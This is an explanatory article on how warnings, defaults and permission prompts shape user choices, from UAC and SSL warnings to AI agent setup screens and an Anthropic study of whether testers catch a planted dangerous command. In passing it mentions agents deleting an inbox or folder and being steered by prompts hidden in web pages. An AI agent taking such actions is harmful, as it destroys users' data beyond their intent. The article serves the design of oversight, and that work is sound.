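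A dialog's acceptance rate is hard to interpret on its own, because in these experiments the same people, with the same knowledge of cookies, gave different answers when one button was moved behind a click. In an agent's setup, the equivalent question is whether the more cautious option is on the screen where the user decides. OpenClaw's No is on the same screen as its warning, while Antigravity's Security Preset isn't part of the first launch.

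### Continuing anyway

It is harder to show that people understand a warning and carry on because they want the product. The best evidence comes from an experiment on spyware. When spyware is openly disclosed, it offers users something useful in exchange for giving up private data or putting up with advertising. In *Noticing Notice*, Good, Grossklags and colleagues (2007) asked 222 people, nearly all aged 25 or under, to decide whether to install three real programs with the brand names removed. Everyone who completed an installation was shown the full licence agreement. One group also saw a short summary of it before installing, and another saw the summary immediately afterwards, with a chance to uninstall.

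At the end, everyone read the summaries and said whether they would install each program. Good and colleagues used the answers to measure regret. Each cell below gives the share of people who ended up with the program, followed by the share of those people who would still choose it.

| Program | No summary | Summary before installing | Summary after installing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather information | 70.3%; 2.2% | 29.5%; 30.4% | 22.5%; 22.2% |
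| Browser toolbar | 90.6%; 62.1% | 71.8%; 82.1% | 67.5%; 87.0% |
| File sharing | 85.9%; 18.2% | 30.8%; 33.3% | 23.8%; 47.4% |

Without a summary, 70% installed the weather program, and almost none of them wanted it once they knew its terms. They cared about the terms but hadn't known them, even though the licence had been on their screens. Likewise, many people in the group that saw the summary afterwards accepted the full licence, then removed the program after seeing a shorter version of the same information.

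People who accepted the weather program spent longer on the summary when it came after installation. Those who saw it first and installed the program anyway had spent an average of 3.4 seconds on it, compared with 59.2 seconds for those who declined. The installers had hardly read it, so their later regret came mostly from not reading. People who saw the summary after installation and kept the program spent 14.5 seconds on it. Good and colleagues suggest that people are absorbed in the steps during an installation and can take in more afterward.

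But some people may be reluctant to remove a program once they have installed it. Most of those who kept the weather program after seeing the summary later said, when shown the terms again, that they wouldn't install it. Good and colleagues offer several explanations for keeping a program, including emotional investment in something already installed and curiosity about trying it, but they couldn't tell which was right. The weather program group had fewer than 20 people, and seeing the terms again may have hinted at the answer the researchers expected. So the experiment suggests that people sometimes continue against their own judgment, but doesn't establish how often.

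More than two-thirds of the people who saw the toolbar's summary kept the toolbar, and over 80% of those stood by their decision. Continuing after a warning is a failure only if the person would have decided otherwise on reflection. Some users who read OpenClaw's warning and select Yes will have judged that an assistant with access to their files is worth the risk.

### What carries over to agents

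Agents probably make it even harder for people to understand what they are agreeing to. Each Android permission had a fixed meaning, and people still couldn't work out whether an app could send a text. Connecting a mailbox to an agent also involves permissions for particular resources, but the agent's later actions depend on what the user asks, how the model interprets it and what it reads along the way. The traveller bound for Lisbon might understand "send email on your behalf" perfectly and still not foresee that the agent will write to their manager to ask for the Friday off. The setup dialog couldn't have listed that email, because neither the user nor the vendor knew about it yet.

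Felt and colleagues recommended that permission screens describe risks instead of resources, for example by replacing "full Internet access" with "use your data plan". Describing the risks is difficult when an agent can make thousands of different errors. OpenClaw's warning about bad prompts describes a risk, but it means little to a user who doesn't know that a web page can contain one. It is easier to state what an agent will never do, as Anthropic does when it says that Claude in Chrome isn't allowed to make purchases. With a short list of prohibitions, users also wouldn't have to infer what an agent can't do from a list of its permissions, an inference that Felt's participants found very difficult to make about apps.

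People may pay more attention to an agent's setup than to a cookie banner. A banner interrupts someone who came to read the news, and participants in Farronato and colleagues' study visited about 53 websites a week. Someone installing an agent has set out to do so, and may expect to make some decisions when giving software access to their email. OpenClaw's users also have to move the cursor off No, so few can miss the question entirely.

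Still, installing a phone app was a deliberate act too. When Felt's participants chose a coupon app, 22 of 25 read its reviews, but only about one in six looked at its permissions. The extra care people take over an agent could likewise go into comparing features and prices, and a user who has spent an evening on that comparison has more reason to continue when the warning appears. More deliberate installation might therefore mean that fewer people miss the warning but more see it and continue anyway.

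People may also accept a dialog without reading it because they trust the vendor. Farronato's participants most often said they accepted cookies because they trusted the website, and they accepted more often on sites they knew. Many people will get their first agent from a company whose search engine or chatbot they have used for years. They can learn something about the company from that experience, but very little about how the agent will behave with write access to their inbox.

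Reviews and news reports could inform people whom the setup screen doesn't. Six of Felt's 25 interviewees had learned about permissions that way, and one had downloaded few apps since reading a newspaper article about permissions. Felt and colleagues hoped that the minority who understood permissions could protect everyone else by writing about them. A report of an agent deleting someone's inbox probably conveys the danger better than a list of scopes. But reviews of agents go out of date quickly when vendors change the presets as often as OpenClaw has.

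## How strongly do defaults determine what people end up with?

Presetting an option tends to make people end up with it more often, which researchers call the default effect. They have measured it mostly in pension plans, organ donor registers and shopping. The effect is usually large at first but varies widely from case to case, and in pension saving much of it wears off.

### Pension plans and donor registers

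The best-known evidence comes from 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that American employers offer. New employees traditionally have to sign up, but Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a company that enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) draws on that study and later ones to report that automatic enrolment can raise participation among new hires by more than 50 percentage points. Initially, about three-quarters of those enrolled kept both the preset contribution rate and investments.

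The same inertia can keep people on a poor setting. Most companies with automatic enrolment used to preset a contribution of 2% or 3% of pay, although employees who chose for themselves picked 7% on average. At such companies, it typically took more than two years for half the employees to switch from the preset rate.

Organ donation is the other standard example. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people online whether they would be donors and varied only the default, which respondents could change with one click. *In the Literature* (2005) reports that 42% agreed when they had to opt in and 82% when they had to opt out. With no default, so that everyone had to pick an answer, 79% agreed. In this case, opt-in was the default that moved people away from what they chose when asked directly.

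Registers show a similar contrast between countries, but registration is only one step towards a transplant. A country that presumes consent may count people as donors even if they have never thought about it, so high numbers there don't show that people are more willing to donate, as *Nudging to donate organs* points out. Families can often still refuse. England switched to presumed consent in May 2020, and its consent rates have not risen since, according to *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems*. Spain, with a similar legal framework, had 46.7 donors per million people in 2022, far more than England.

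The Dutch figures are more encouraging. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* reports that families consented in at most 48% of cases under the old opt-in system and in 60% in 2021, after the switch, though the rate had fallen to 56% by 2025. The evidence across countries is mixed. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) concludes that presumed consent is one of many factors, along with investment in the hospital services that recover organs.

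Explicitly agreeing to something seems to count for more than saying nothing. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite figures from New England, where organ donors have to opt in. Among medically suitable brain-dead patients, organ recovery rates were 33 to 44 percentage points higher for those who had registered. Some of that gap may exist because the families of people who register would have agreed anyway.

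An agent's default has the same limitation. A vendor that turns on permission prompts by default can be fairly sure that most new users will see them, but the default can't make anyone read them.

### Why people keep a default

Researchers usually give three explanations for why people keep defaults. Changing a default takes effort, both to decide what one wants and to click through the change. People may also take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. And the default can become a reference point, so that people feel they already have it and judge the alternative by what they would give up.

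Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2010) tried to separate these causes in *Partitioning Default Effects*. Participants imagined that a contractor had fitted their renovated home with 18 bulbs, either cheap incandescent ones or efficient fluorescent ones that cost six times as much. The contractor offered to swap them without charging for labour. The first experiment's analysis included 190 people. When incandescent bulbs were already installed, 43.8% chose them, compared with 20.2% when fluorescent bulbs were installed.

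Participants wrote down their thoughts before choosing a bulb. Afterwards they rated how much they had gone along with what the contractor seemed to want, and how much they had simply taken the easier option. Neither rating predicted who kept the default, but the written thoughts did. People tended to list the advantages of the installed bulb earlier, and to list more of them.

A third experiment tested whether the order of participants' thoughts affected their choice. When participants had to consider the case for the installed bulb first, the default shifted choices by 39 percentage points. When they had to consider the case for the other bulb first, it shifted them by only 7 points, which was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that a reference point can produce a default effect, but the choice was hypothetical and swapping the bulbs took almost no work, so effort was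 unlikely to have much influence on the results.

*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) describes an experiment with real money. The Afghan phone company Roshan offered 949 employees a savings account. A lottery decided whether each employee saved 5% of salary or nothing by default, and whether the company would add a bonus of 0%, 25% or 50% to their savings. Starting employees at 5% raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as the 50% bonus did.

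The lottery was public, so employees had little reason to see their starting rate as advice. Only 6 of 472 employees actively chose the 5% rate, and most who opted in chose the maximum of 10%. Switching was easy, since employees only had to text the personnel department. Forgetting also explains little of why people kept their starting rate, since only 6 of the 224 people who received a reminder with the number to call changed it.

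A financial consultation worked better, and 54 of the 469 employees offered one changed their rate. The part of the consultation most closely associated with switching showed people how much they would save at different rates. Employees who tended to put off unpleasant tasks in other tests were more likely to keep the rate the lottery had assigned them. Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that people stay with the default mainly because working out the right rate is hard and they keep postponing it.

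Many users of AI agents are probably in that position. Claude Code users can leave auto mode with one key combination, but first they have to decide whether fewer interruptions are worth more uncaught mistakes. That is a harder question than how much to save. If the Afghan result applies here too, a notice explaining how to switch will lead few people to do so. An estimate of what each setting would mean for their own work might persuade more.

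A lottery set the default in the Afghan experiment, so the default did not imply advice, and the results cannot show how much advice matters elsewhere. Carroll and colleagues report that after the company Madrian and Shea studied introduced automatic enrolment, existing employees began to move money into the default fund, although the default had never applied to them. They did not copy the default contribution rate. They seem to have taken the company's choice as guidance on investments, which they knew little about, and to have trusted their own judgment on how much they could afford to save.

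For a newcomer, an autonomy setting is surely more like the choice of fund. But a vendor may not mean its preset as advice. OpenClaw's default mode, for example, isn't the one it recommends for coding agents, so a user who takes the default as advice is misled.

### How far the average can be trusted

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants in total, that compared opt-out and opt-in designs. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. In studies with a yes-or-no outcome, people chose an option about 27 percentage points more often when it was the default.

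Results varied widely around that average. Forty-six were significantly positive, ten were not significant, and in two the default significantly reduced the share of people who took the option. Almost none of the variation came from sampling error. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases than for other decisions, and worse for environmental ones. They also worked better in studies where independent raters thought the design conveyed a recommendation or made the default feel like the status quo. The raters' scores for the effort of switching were not related to the size of the effect, but Jachimowicz and colleagues caution that few of the studies made switching much harder in one version than in another. Chile, by contrast, made refusing organ donation much harder when it replaced a tick box with a notarised statement.

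Journals are more likely to publish striking results than null ones, which can inflate a pooled average. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, large effects were missing, so their correction raised the estimate to 0.80. They also warn that one of their checks is unreliable when results vary this much.

The evidence is weaker for nudges in general, meaning changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled over 200 studies and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with a different correction for publication bias and got 0.04, which is close to zero. They still found that effects varied, so some nudges may work well, and their evidence was inconclusive for the group that includes defaults.

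The dispute is a reason to distrust any single average, including 0.68. It weakens the case for defaults in particular less, because some of the strongest evidence comes from payroll records at whole companies and from the Afghan experiment, where the effects were far too large to have been produced by selective publication of chance results.

Defaults have less influence when few people want the preset option. Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, studied a plan with an unusually high default contribution, and only 25% of employees were still at that rate a year after being hired. Defaults may also have less influence when people take longer to decide, but the evidence is mixed. In the four experiments of *The Limits of Defaults*, a default helped most when people decided quickly, and its advantage was trivial or absent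 when they took longer. In Dinner and colleagues' second light-bulb experiment, however, people who decided slowly kept the default about as often as those who decided quickly.

People often install software in a hurry. Columbia Business School, describing Johnson's research, notes that every click on "next" in a quick installation accepts a default. Defaults also affect privacy choices. In an online experiment by Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), roughly twice as many people agreed to be contacted about further surveys when the form presumed agreement. Hiding the refusal option on a cookie banner, as Farronato and colleagues did, works much like a default, although visitors still have to press something.

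Software also has "reuse defaults", which pension plans mostly lack. Decision Science News distinguishes these defaults, which apply when someone uses a product again, from the configuration the product starts with. Claude in Chrome's side panel, for example, keeps the last approval mode the user picked. If the traveller to Lisbon relaxes the mode for one dull booking form, the next task will start in that mode too, even if it involves a bank.

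### What remains after a few years

Early studies of automatic saving mostly looked at people who stayed with their employer, and often only at their first year or so. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined later outcomes. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after nine companies introduced automatic policies with 55,937 hired in the year before. Each company introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly contribution increases, or both.

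Calculated in the way earlier research suggested, these policies raised saving by an average of 2.6% of income. The full calculation gave 0.6%. There were several reasons for the drop:

- Employees without a helpful default caught up. Many of them signed up or raised their contributions on their own within a few years.
- People refused the automatic increases more often than researchers had expected. Earlier work suggested that 85% would accept. At 21 companies, an average of 43% accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third.
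- Many employees changed jobs before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions.
- People who left withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts as cash.

The sample of companies is small, and acceptance was higher in plans run by the investment company Vanguard, where about 60% of people accepted the increases. But when Choi and colleagues adjusted their figures to match Vanguard's, the effects of policies with automatic increases were still only about 1% of income.

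Cashing out has no equivalent for an agent's autonomy setting, but users may well catch up as they learn what an agent does and adjust it. A late change does less harm in saving than with agents, though, because a person who joins a pension plan two years late can contribute more afterwards. If an agent with a loose default deletes a folder in its second week, tightening the setting in the third month won't restore the folder.

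### When it is better to have no default

The alternative is active choice, where no option is preset and the user must pick one to continue. Carroll and colleagues studied a large financial company that had used it almost by accident. Until late 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the retirement plan. Nothing happened to those who didn't, but the form came in a packet with legally required forms, and the personnel department sent reminders. Only about 5% didn't return it. Then the company moved to a telephone system, and employees who wanted to join had to call.

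Three months after being hired, 69% of employees under active choice had joined the plan, compared with 41% under the telephone system. The telephone group took 30 months to reach 69%, and the gap in enrolment narrowed to 5 percentage points after three and a half years. The deadline didn't seem to make people choose carelessly, since their contribution rates were much like those that similar employees without a deadline eventually chose. The company also replaced paper with a phone line and changed other features of the plan at the same time, so active choice may not account for the whole difference. Carroll and colleagues think most of these changes made joining more attractive, which would mean that their estimate of the effect is too low.

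The Afghan experiment supports the same conclusion. Of the 161 employees who started at zero with no bonus, one opted in during the first two pay periods. When the trial ended six months later and everyone had to decide, about a third of that group chose to save. They had gained some experience by then, but their earlier inaction was a poor guide to what they wanted.

Carroll and colleagues also built a model of when each design is best. Suppose a person's ideal setting is *s* and the default is *d*. Each period spent at the default costs *L* = κ(*s* − *d*)², where κ is a constant, so a default twice as far from the ideal costs four times as much. Leaving the default takes a one-time effort, *c*, which is low in a quiet week and high in a busy one. The person waits until the effort falls below some threshold. If the chance of that in any period is *p*, the expected total loss φ satisfies

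φ = *p* × (average effort when the person acts) + (1 − *p*) × (*L* + φ).

Solving for φ gives

φ = (average effort when the person acts) + *L* × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

The last term is the expected loss from delay. If a user has a one-in-five chance each week of getting round to changing a wrong setting, and loses 3 units each week until then, they can expect to lose 3 × 0.8/0.2 = 12 units before changing it.

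Some delay is sensible because people can wait for a quiet week. But people who give too much weight to today's effort set their threshold too low, which lowers *p* and lengthens the delay. Those who lose most want something moderately different from the default, so it harms them but not enough to make them change it soon. Some of them would be better off with a much worse default, because they would change it at once.

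In the model, a default in the middle of the range is best when people have similar needs and don't procrastinate much. If their needs differ widely and they procrastinate only a little, the best default is near one end, because it suits the people close to it and leads those far from it to opt out quickly. Active choice is best when people procrastinate badly, even if their needs differ only slightly, and its advantage grows as their needs diverge.

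All of this assumes that people know better than the planner what suits them. When they don't, Carroll and colleagues favour a well-chosen default. They would have employees choose how much to save but let a default determine how the money is invested.

An agent's user and its vendor each know something the other doesn't. The user knows that one folder holds holiday photos and another holds a client's tax records, while the vendor knows, or could measure, how often the agent makes a mistake. Under Carroll and colleagues' division, a setup screen might require the user to choose whether the agent may send email unsupervised, while the vendor presets technical protections such as the sandbox.

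### An example with 100 users

In the model, saving too much is as bad as saving too little. With AI agents, too much autonomy is usually worse than too much caution, and that difference can outweigh everything else. The numbers below are invented to show how.

In a hypothetical group of 100 new users of an agent, 60 would be best served by a setting that asks before acting and 40 by one that acts automatically. Whichever setting is the default, 80% of the users it doesn't suit keep it and the rest switch. A user who gets needless prompts loses 1 unit, and a user exposed to needless risk loses 10.

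If the default is to ask first, 32 of the 40 users suited to automatic operation keep getting prompts they don't need, for a total harm of 32. If the default is automatic, 48 of the 60 cautious users stay exposed, for a total harm of 480. If everyone has to choose and 15% of each group picks the wrong setting, nine cautious users are needlessly exposed and six of the others are needlessly prompted, for a total harm of 96.

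Active choice is far better than the automatic default but produces three times the loss of ask-first. To beat ask-first, it would need an error rate below 5%, which looks hard to achieve given how badly people understood Android's permissions. The ranking also depends on the mix of users. If only twenty users needed prompts and eighty didn't, the loss would be 42 with active choice, 64 with ask-first and 160 with the automatic default.

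Assuming that mismatched users are equally likely to keep either default probably overstates the cost of ask-first. Each unwanted prompt reminds users that the setting doesn't fit, while users whose setting is too loose may notice nothing until something goes wrong. If only half of the mismatched users stayed with ask-first, its cost would fall from 32 to 20.

The example also assumes that prompts protect the people who need them, and this assumption matters much more. If users approve prompts without reading them, the sixty cautious users suffer most of the harm anyway and put up with the interruptions as well. The table therefore assigns an interruption burden of 1 unit to everyone who gets prompts, and varies how much of the harm the prompts prevent. It leaves the mix of users, the 80% and the 15% unchanged.

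| Harm that prompts prevent | Ask-first default | Automatic default | Active choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 92 | 492 | 147 |
| 50% | 392 | 552 | 402 |
| 30% | 512 | 576 | 504 |
| 10% | 632 | 600 | 606 |

Ask-first is the best design when prompts prevent more than about 39% of the harm. Between roughly 12% and 39%, active choice is slightly better. Below about 12%, the automatic default produces the smallest total loss, because prompts that almost nobody reads annoy users and prevent little harm. At 10%, the harm a prompt prevents for a cautious user exactly equals the nuisance it adds, so the sixty cautious users lose 10 units each under every design. The totals then differ only in how many of the other forty users are interrupted without benefit.

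The bottom row is little reason to choose the automatic default, because all three designs do badly there. A vendor in that position would gain far more by reducing the harm, with a sandbox or a good automated reviewer, than by changing which setting comes first.

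## Does asking before every action protect users better?

In the invented example of 100 users, asking first was the best default only if prompts prevented more than about 39% of the harm. Whether they do depends on how people respond to a question they have already answered many times. Microsoft and browser makers faced this problem long before anyone sold AI agents, and they published detailed data on it.

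### Windows Vista starts to ask

Home computers used to run with full administrator rights most of the time, so a program could change the system without the owner noticing. Fathi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of the core of Windows, reported in *User Account Control* (2008) that 75% of machines had a single account with these rights. Software makers relied on these rights, so many programs failed on the restricted accounts that companies give employees and parents give children. Windows Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC) to deal with both problems.

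Under UAC, an administrator who logs in receives two security tokens, which determine what a program may do. Programs normally run with the weaker one. When a program needs the stronger one, for example to install software, Windows dims the screen and asks the user to approve. The prompt appears on a separate "secure desktop", where malware can't imitate or draw over it.

People saw at least one prompt in 50% of their sessions in Vista's first months, and in 33% after the first major update, Service Pack 1. On home computers, administrators allowed 89% of prompts before the update and 91% after it. In a laboratory study at Microsoft, only 13% of participants could give specific reasons why a UAC dialog had appeared, and some didn't remember seeing one. Fathi worried that so many prompts were leading people to answer out of habit.

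The prompts had more effect on software makers. The number of programs and tasks that triggered a prompt fell from 775,312 to 168,149 by August 2008, as developers rewrote software that had never needed administrator rights. That made Windows safer even for people who approved every prompt, because fewer programs had full control of the machine.

Microsoft never presented the prompt mainly as a defence. Russinovich writes in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* (2009) that its primary purpose was convenience. Without it, people would have had to switch to an administrator account for each system change, and most would have switched once and stayed there. He also says that the vast majority of users don't read the dialog.

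Reading the dialog might not have helped much. It named the program and, if the program was digitally signed, its publisher, but it didn't list the other files the program would load. Malware already on the computer could replace an unsigned installer with its own version, and the user would still see the same file name. Similarly, if a coding agent asks permission to run `python tidy.py`, a user who approves without opening the script doesn't know what it will do.

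UAC also left users' own data unprotected. Russinovich points out that malware can steal or delete all of it without administrator rights. That data is most of what someone with an AI agent could lose. An agent could delete the traveller's emails and boarding passes without triggering UAC, because they are not system files. Agents' own prompts do cover such actions, which is an improvement, but as a result these prompts appear far more often than UAC's.

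### What Microsoft changed in Windows 7

Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* (2009) described the four levels of prompting that Windows 7 would offer. The strictest kept Vista's behaviour and asked about every system change. The new default asked only when a program tried to make changes, not when the user changed Windows settings. The third level did the same without the secure desktop, and the fourth turned UAC off. Microsoft expected people who saw fewer prompts to concentrate on the ones that remained.

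To make this work, Windows began automatically giving administrator rights to many of its own components. The components had to carry the Windows signature and sit in folders that ordinary programs can't modify. But Russinovich acknowledges that, as several people had noticed, other software could exploit the automatic approvals to gain administrator rights.

Users also asked Microsoft for a list of trusted programs that could skip the prompt. Microsoft refused, partly because a developer could write an installer that added the program to the list once the user approved the installation. Agent vendors mostly do offer such exceptions, through allow rules, but Microsoft's concern still applies to some of their products. In Gemini CLI, for instance, if the user trusts a folder, settings in that folder can approve tools automatically.

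Changing how often Windows prompts people doesn't help them understand what the prompts are for. Fathi concedes that Vista's dialogs were hard to decipher and often forgettable. People who analysed each prompt could gain some security, but those who didn't read the prompts were only annoyed.

Clearer dialogs can help users understand why a prompt has appeared. When Microsoft tested new designs for Windows 7, 83% of participants could explain specifically why the dialog had appeared, compared with 13% in the earlier study. Fathi doesn't report whether those participants were any better at refusing a malicious program.

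### Browser warnings that people heed

The evidence from browsers is more encouraging. When a browser opens a secure page, it checks a certificate that should prove the server's identity. If the check fails, the browser shows what researchers call an SSL warning. Someone may be intercepting the connection, or the website may be badly configured.

Early laboratory studies suggested that browsers' SSL warnings were close to useless. In *Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009), 100 participants saw them while looking up information. On a bank's website, 90% continued past the warning in both Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, compared with 55% in Firefox 3, which had a new warning design. Co-author Lorrie Faith Cranor told a reporter that security warnings "are not an effective way of addressing computer security", according to iTnews' *Browser SSL warnings shown to be ineffective*.

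Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, checked this against ordinary browsing, using anonymised reports from Firefox and Chrome that covered more than 25 million warnings. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked past.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a phishing scam | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

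People heeded most of the warnings they saw for five of the six types. The data came only from users who shared statistics with the browser makers, and the Firefox SSL figure is based on about 11,000 warnings shown to people testing early versions. But the malware and phishing samples are large, and people heeded warnings far more often than the laboratory work implied.

The laboratory setting may explain part of the difference. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues replicated *Crying Wolf*, 80% of Firefox users continued to the bank's website, but 46% of participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the study or wanted to finish the task. An earlier experiment by Schechter and colleagues found a similar effect, with people more careful when they had something to lose. Of all 57 participants, 53% clicked past an SSL warning on a banking site, compared with 36% of the group that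 used their own passwords.

The malware warning has two advantages over a typical agent prompt. It is almost always correct, with a false alarm rate that Akhawe and Felt describe as negligible, and it interrupts people only when there is a specific reason to stop. An agent that asks before every command interrupts them whether or not anything is wrong.

Chrome's SSL warning was the exception, and repetition probably explains some of its poor result. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to continue to a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on each visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a person who turns back from one suspicious site but visits another nine times. That person would ignore one of two warnings (50%) in Firefox and nine of ten (90%) in Chrome, so Chrome's warning would look much less effective even though the person's judgment was the same.

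Akhawe and Felt also saw signs of fatigue in how Chrome users responded to SSL errors. Users clicked past the most common error 81.8% of the time and past expired certificates, a rarer error, 57.4% of the time. About half of those who continued past the common error did so within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. However, Akhawe and Felt suggest that an expired certificate may instead be more surprising, because it often appears on a site that worked before.

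Requiring more clicks did little to stop people from bypassing browser warnings. Chrome users bypassed malware warnings more often than Firefox users, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one. About 85% of Firefox users who reached the final confirmation for an SSL error went through with it. Akhawe and Felt suspect that people make a single decision when they see a warning, and that further buttons rarely change it. People also rarely looked for more information, clicking "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings.

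Technical skill did not reliably help either. Linux users and people who ran experimental browser versions clicked past several types of warning more often than other users did. In Chrome's most experimental version, users clicked past 54.8% of malware warnings. They may have been confident their machines were safe, or curious about the blocked site. Akhawe and Felt could only infer skill from the software people used, but the result is a reason not to assume that programmers will review an agent's commands carefully.

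### Making the safe option prominent

Google then redesigned Chrome's SSL warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe rewriting it in plain language and changing the layout. The button for leaving the page became bright blue, while the link for continuing became grey text that appeared only after a click on "Advanced". They call this "opinionated design", because the layout shows which choice is recommended even to someone who doesn't read the words.

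Google tested the text and layout of a new Chrome warning separately on users of early versions of the browser. With the old warning, people turned back 30.9% of the time. The new text in the old layout raised this only to 32.1%, while the new text in the new layout raised it to 58.3%. When Google released the new design to all users, the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty can't account for much of the gain.

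But people didn't understand the new warning much better than the old one. Felt and colleagues asked in a survey whether someone who ignored the error while checking email might get malware or have the email read by a hacker. Only the 49.2% of people who saw the new text and chose the hacker were correct, which is about what guessing would produce, compared with 37.7% for the old Chrome text. With both versions, most people also thought more data was at risk than really was. The new warning protected people mainly by steering them toward the safer choice, which worked because the browser's designers knew which choice that was.

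A designer of agent prompts usually doesn't know in advance which answer is safer. If a traveller asks an agent to book a hotel and the agent requests permission to open the hotel's website, a large blue "Deny" button would be bad advice. If the agent asks to send a scan of the traveller's passport to an address it found on a web page, the same button would be sensible. To give the right advice, the software has to tell these requests apart, and software that can do so reliably has little need to ask about the hotel's website.

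The other obstacle is how often the prompts appear. Most Chrome users at the time saw no more than one SSL warning a month, while Anthropic says that permission prompts can require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

### How quickly attention fades

Habituation is the decline in attention to a warning as people see it repeatedly. A habituated person may hardly see the next prompt. This differs from deciding to check it less carefully, which someone has a reason to do after checking fifty prompts and finding them all harmless.

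*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) measured people's brain activity as they viewed repeated warnings, using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which detects the changes in blood flow that accompany activity. The response in the areas that process vision dropped sharply when people saw a warning for the second time, and it kept falling with further exposures. People can't learn much about how often a warning is right from two viewings, so this early drop is unlikely to reflect a reasoned judgment.

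Anderson and colleagues also tried a "polymorphic" warning, which looks different each time it appears. People's responses to it faded more slowly, both in the scanner and in a second experiment that tracked mouse movements.

A scan lasts about an hour at most, while people use software for years. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues therefore repeated the measurements over a five-day working week in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017). The pattern held, and the polymorphic design kept its advantage throughout.

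The evidence closest to everyday use comes from a three-week field experiment in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), which tested permission warnings on mobile devices. People who saw standard warnings heeded them substantially less by the end. Among people who saw warnings whose appearance changed, adherence declined much more slowly and was still high after three weeks. The experiment showed that people's decisions got worse, which a weaker response in the visual areas of the brain can't prove on its own.

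Habituation may also spread from one kind of message to another, an effect neuroscientists call generalisation. In *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues examine whether people who grow used to frequent notifications also pay less attention to rare security warnings that resemble them. If generalisation happens with agents, years of dismissing update reminders and cookie banners may have partly habituated the traveller before the agent's first prompt appears. Each routine request from the agent could then reduce attention to the dangerous one, since they usually appear in the same box with the same buttons.

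Changing the box's appearance might slow this down, but a prompt for a harmless command would still be a needless interruption. The studies also involved far fewer warnings than some programmers see, so a design that holds people's attention for three weeks of phone use may not do so over several hundred prompts in a week.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Approval rates for agents look similar to those for UAC. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic reported 97% and argued that such a high rate suggests many people approve by reflex.

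A high approval rate is weak evidence on its own that users don't read the prompts. Most commands that a coding agent proposes are safe and useful, as Anthropic also says, so a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Suppose two programmers each see 1,000 prompts, of which five are dangerous and another 25 are harmless but unwanted. One reads every prompt and refuses exactly those 30, while the other refuses 30 at random without reading any. Both approve 97%, but the first stops all five dangerous commands and the second stops an average of 0.15.

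The rise from 93% to 97% is equally hard to interpret. People may have become more habituated between March and August, the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the two figures may cover different groups of users.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but 3% of individual permission requests. Presumably many of the same people respond to both, so they are capable of saying no. A plan describes the agent's intended work in terms of the user's own goal, and it arrives before the work starts, when changing direction is easy. A request to run one shell command comes in the middle of the job and may mean nothing to the user without the steps around it.

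A programmer might reject a plan because it uses the wrong library or leaves out a test, rather than because they noticed something dangerous. Plans give users more to disagree with, and that alone could produce a higher rejection rate even if people read both kinds of request equally carefully. The comparison is good evidence that users engage with plans, but it doesn't show how many dangerous actions they would notice in one.

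### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out whether people check prompts, a researcher has to know which ones they should refuse, so Anthropic planted a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a purpose-built environment for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was under study.

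Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything harmful. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the decisions of Claude Code's automated reviewer on the same commands.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked six. The other two numbers in the table can be calculated from these figures.

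| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Reviewer allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The gap is too large to be due to chance, because with this many testers, sampling error would move the human result by only about two percentage points in either direction.

The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the reviewer. Together they would have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The missed commands were apparently harder for people to spot too, so the testers caught fewer of them than their overall rate would suggest.

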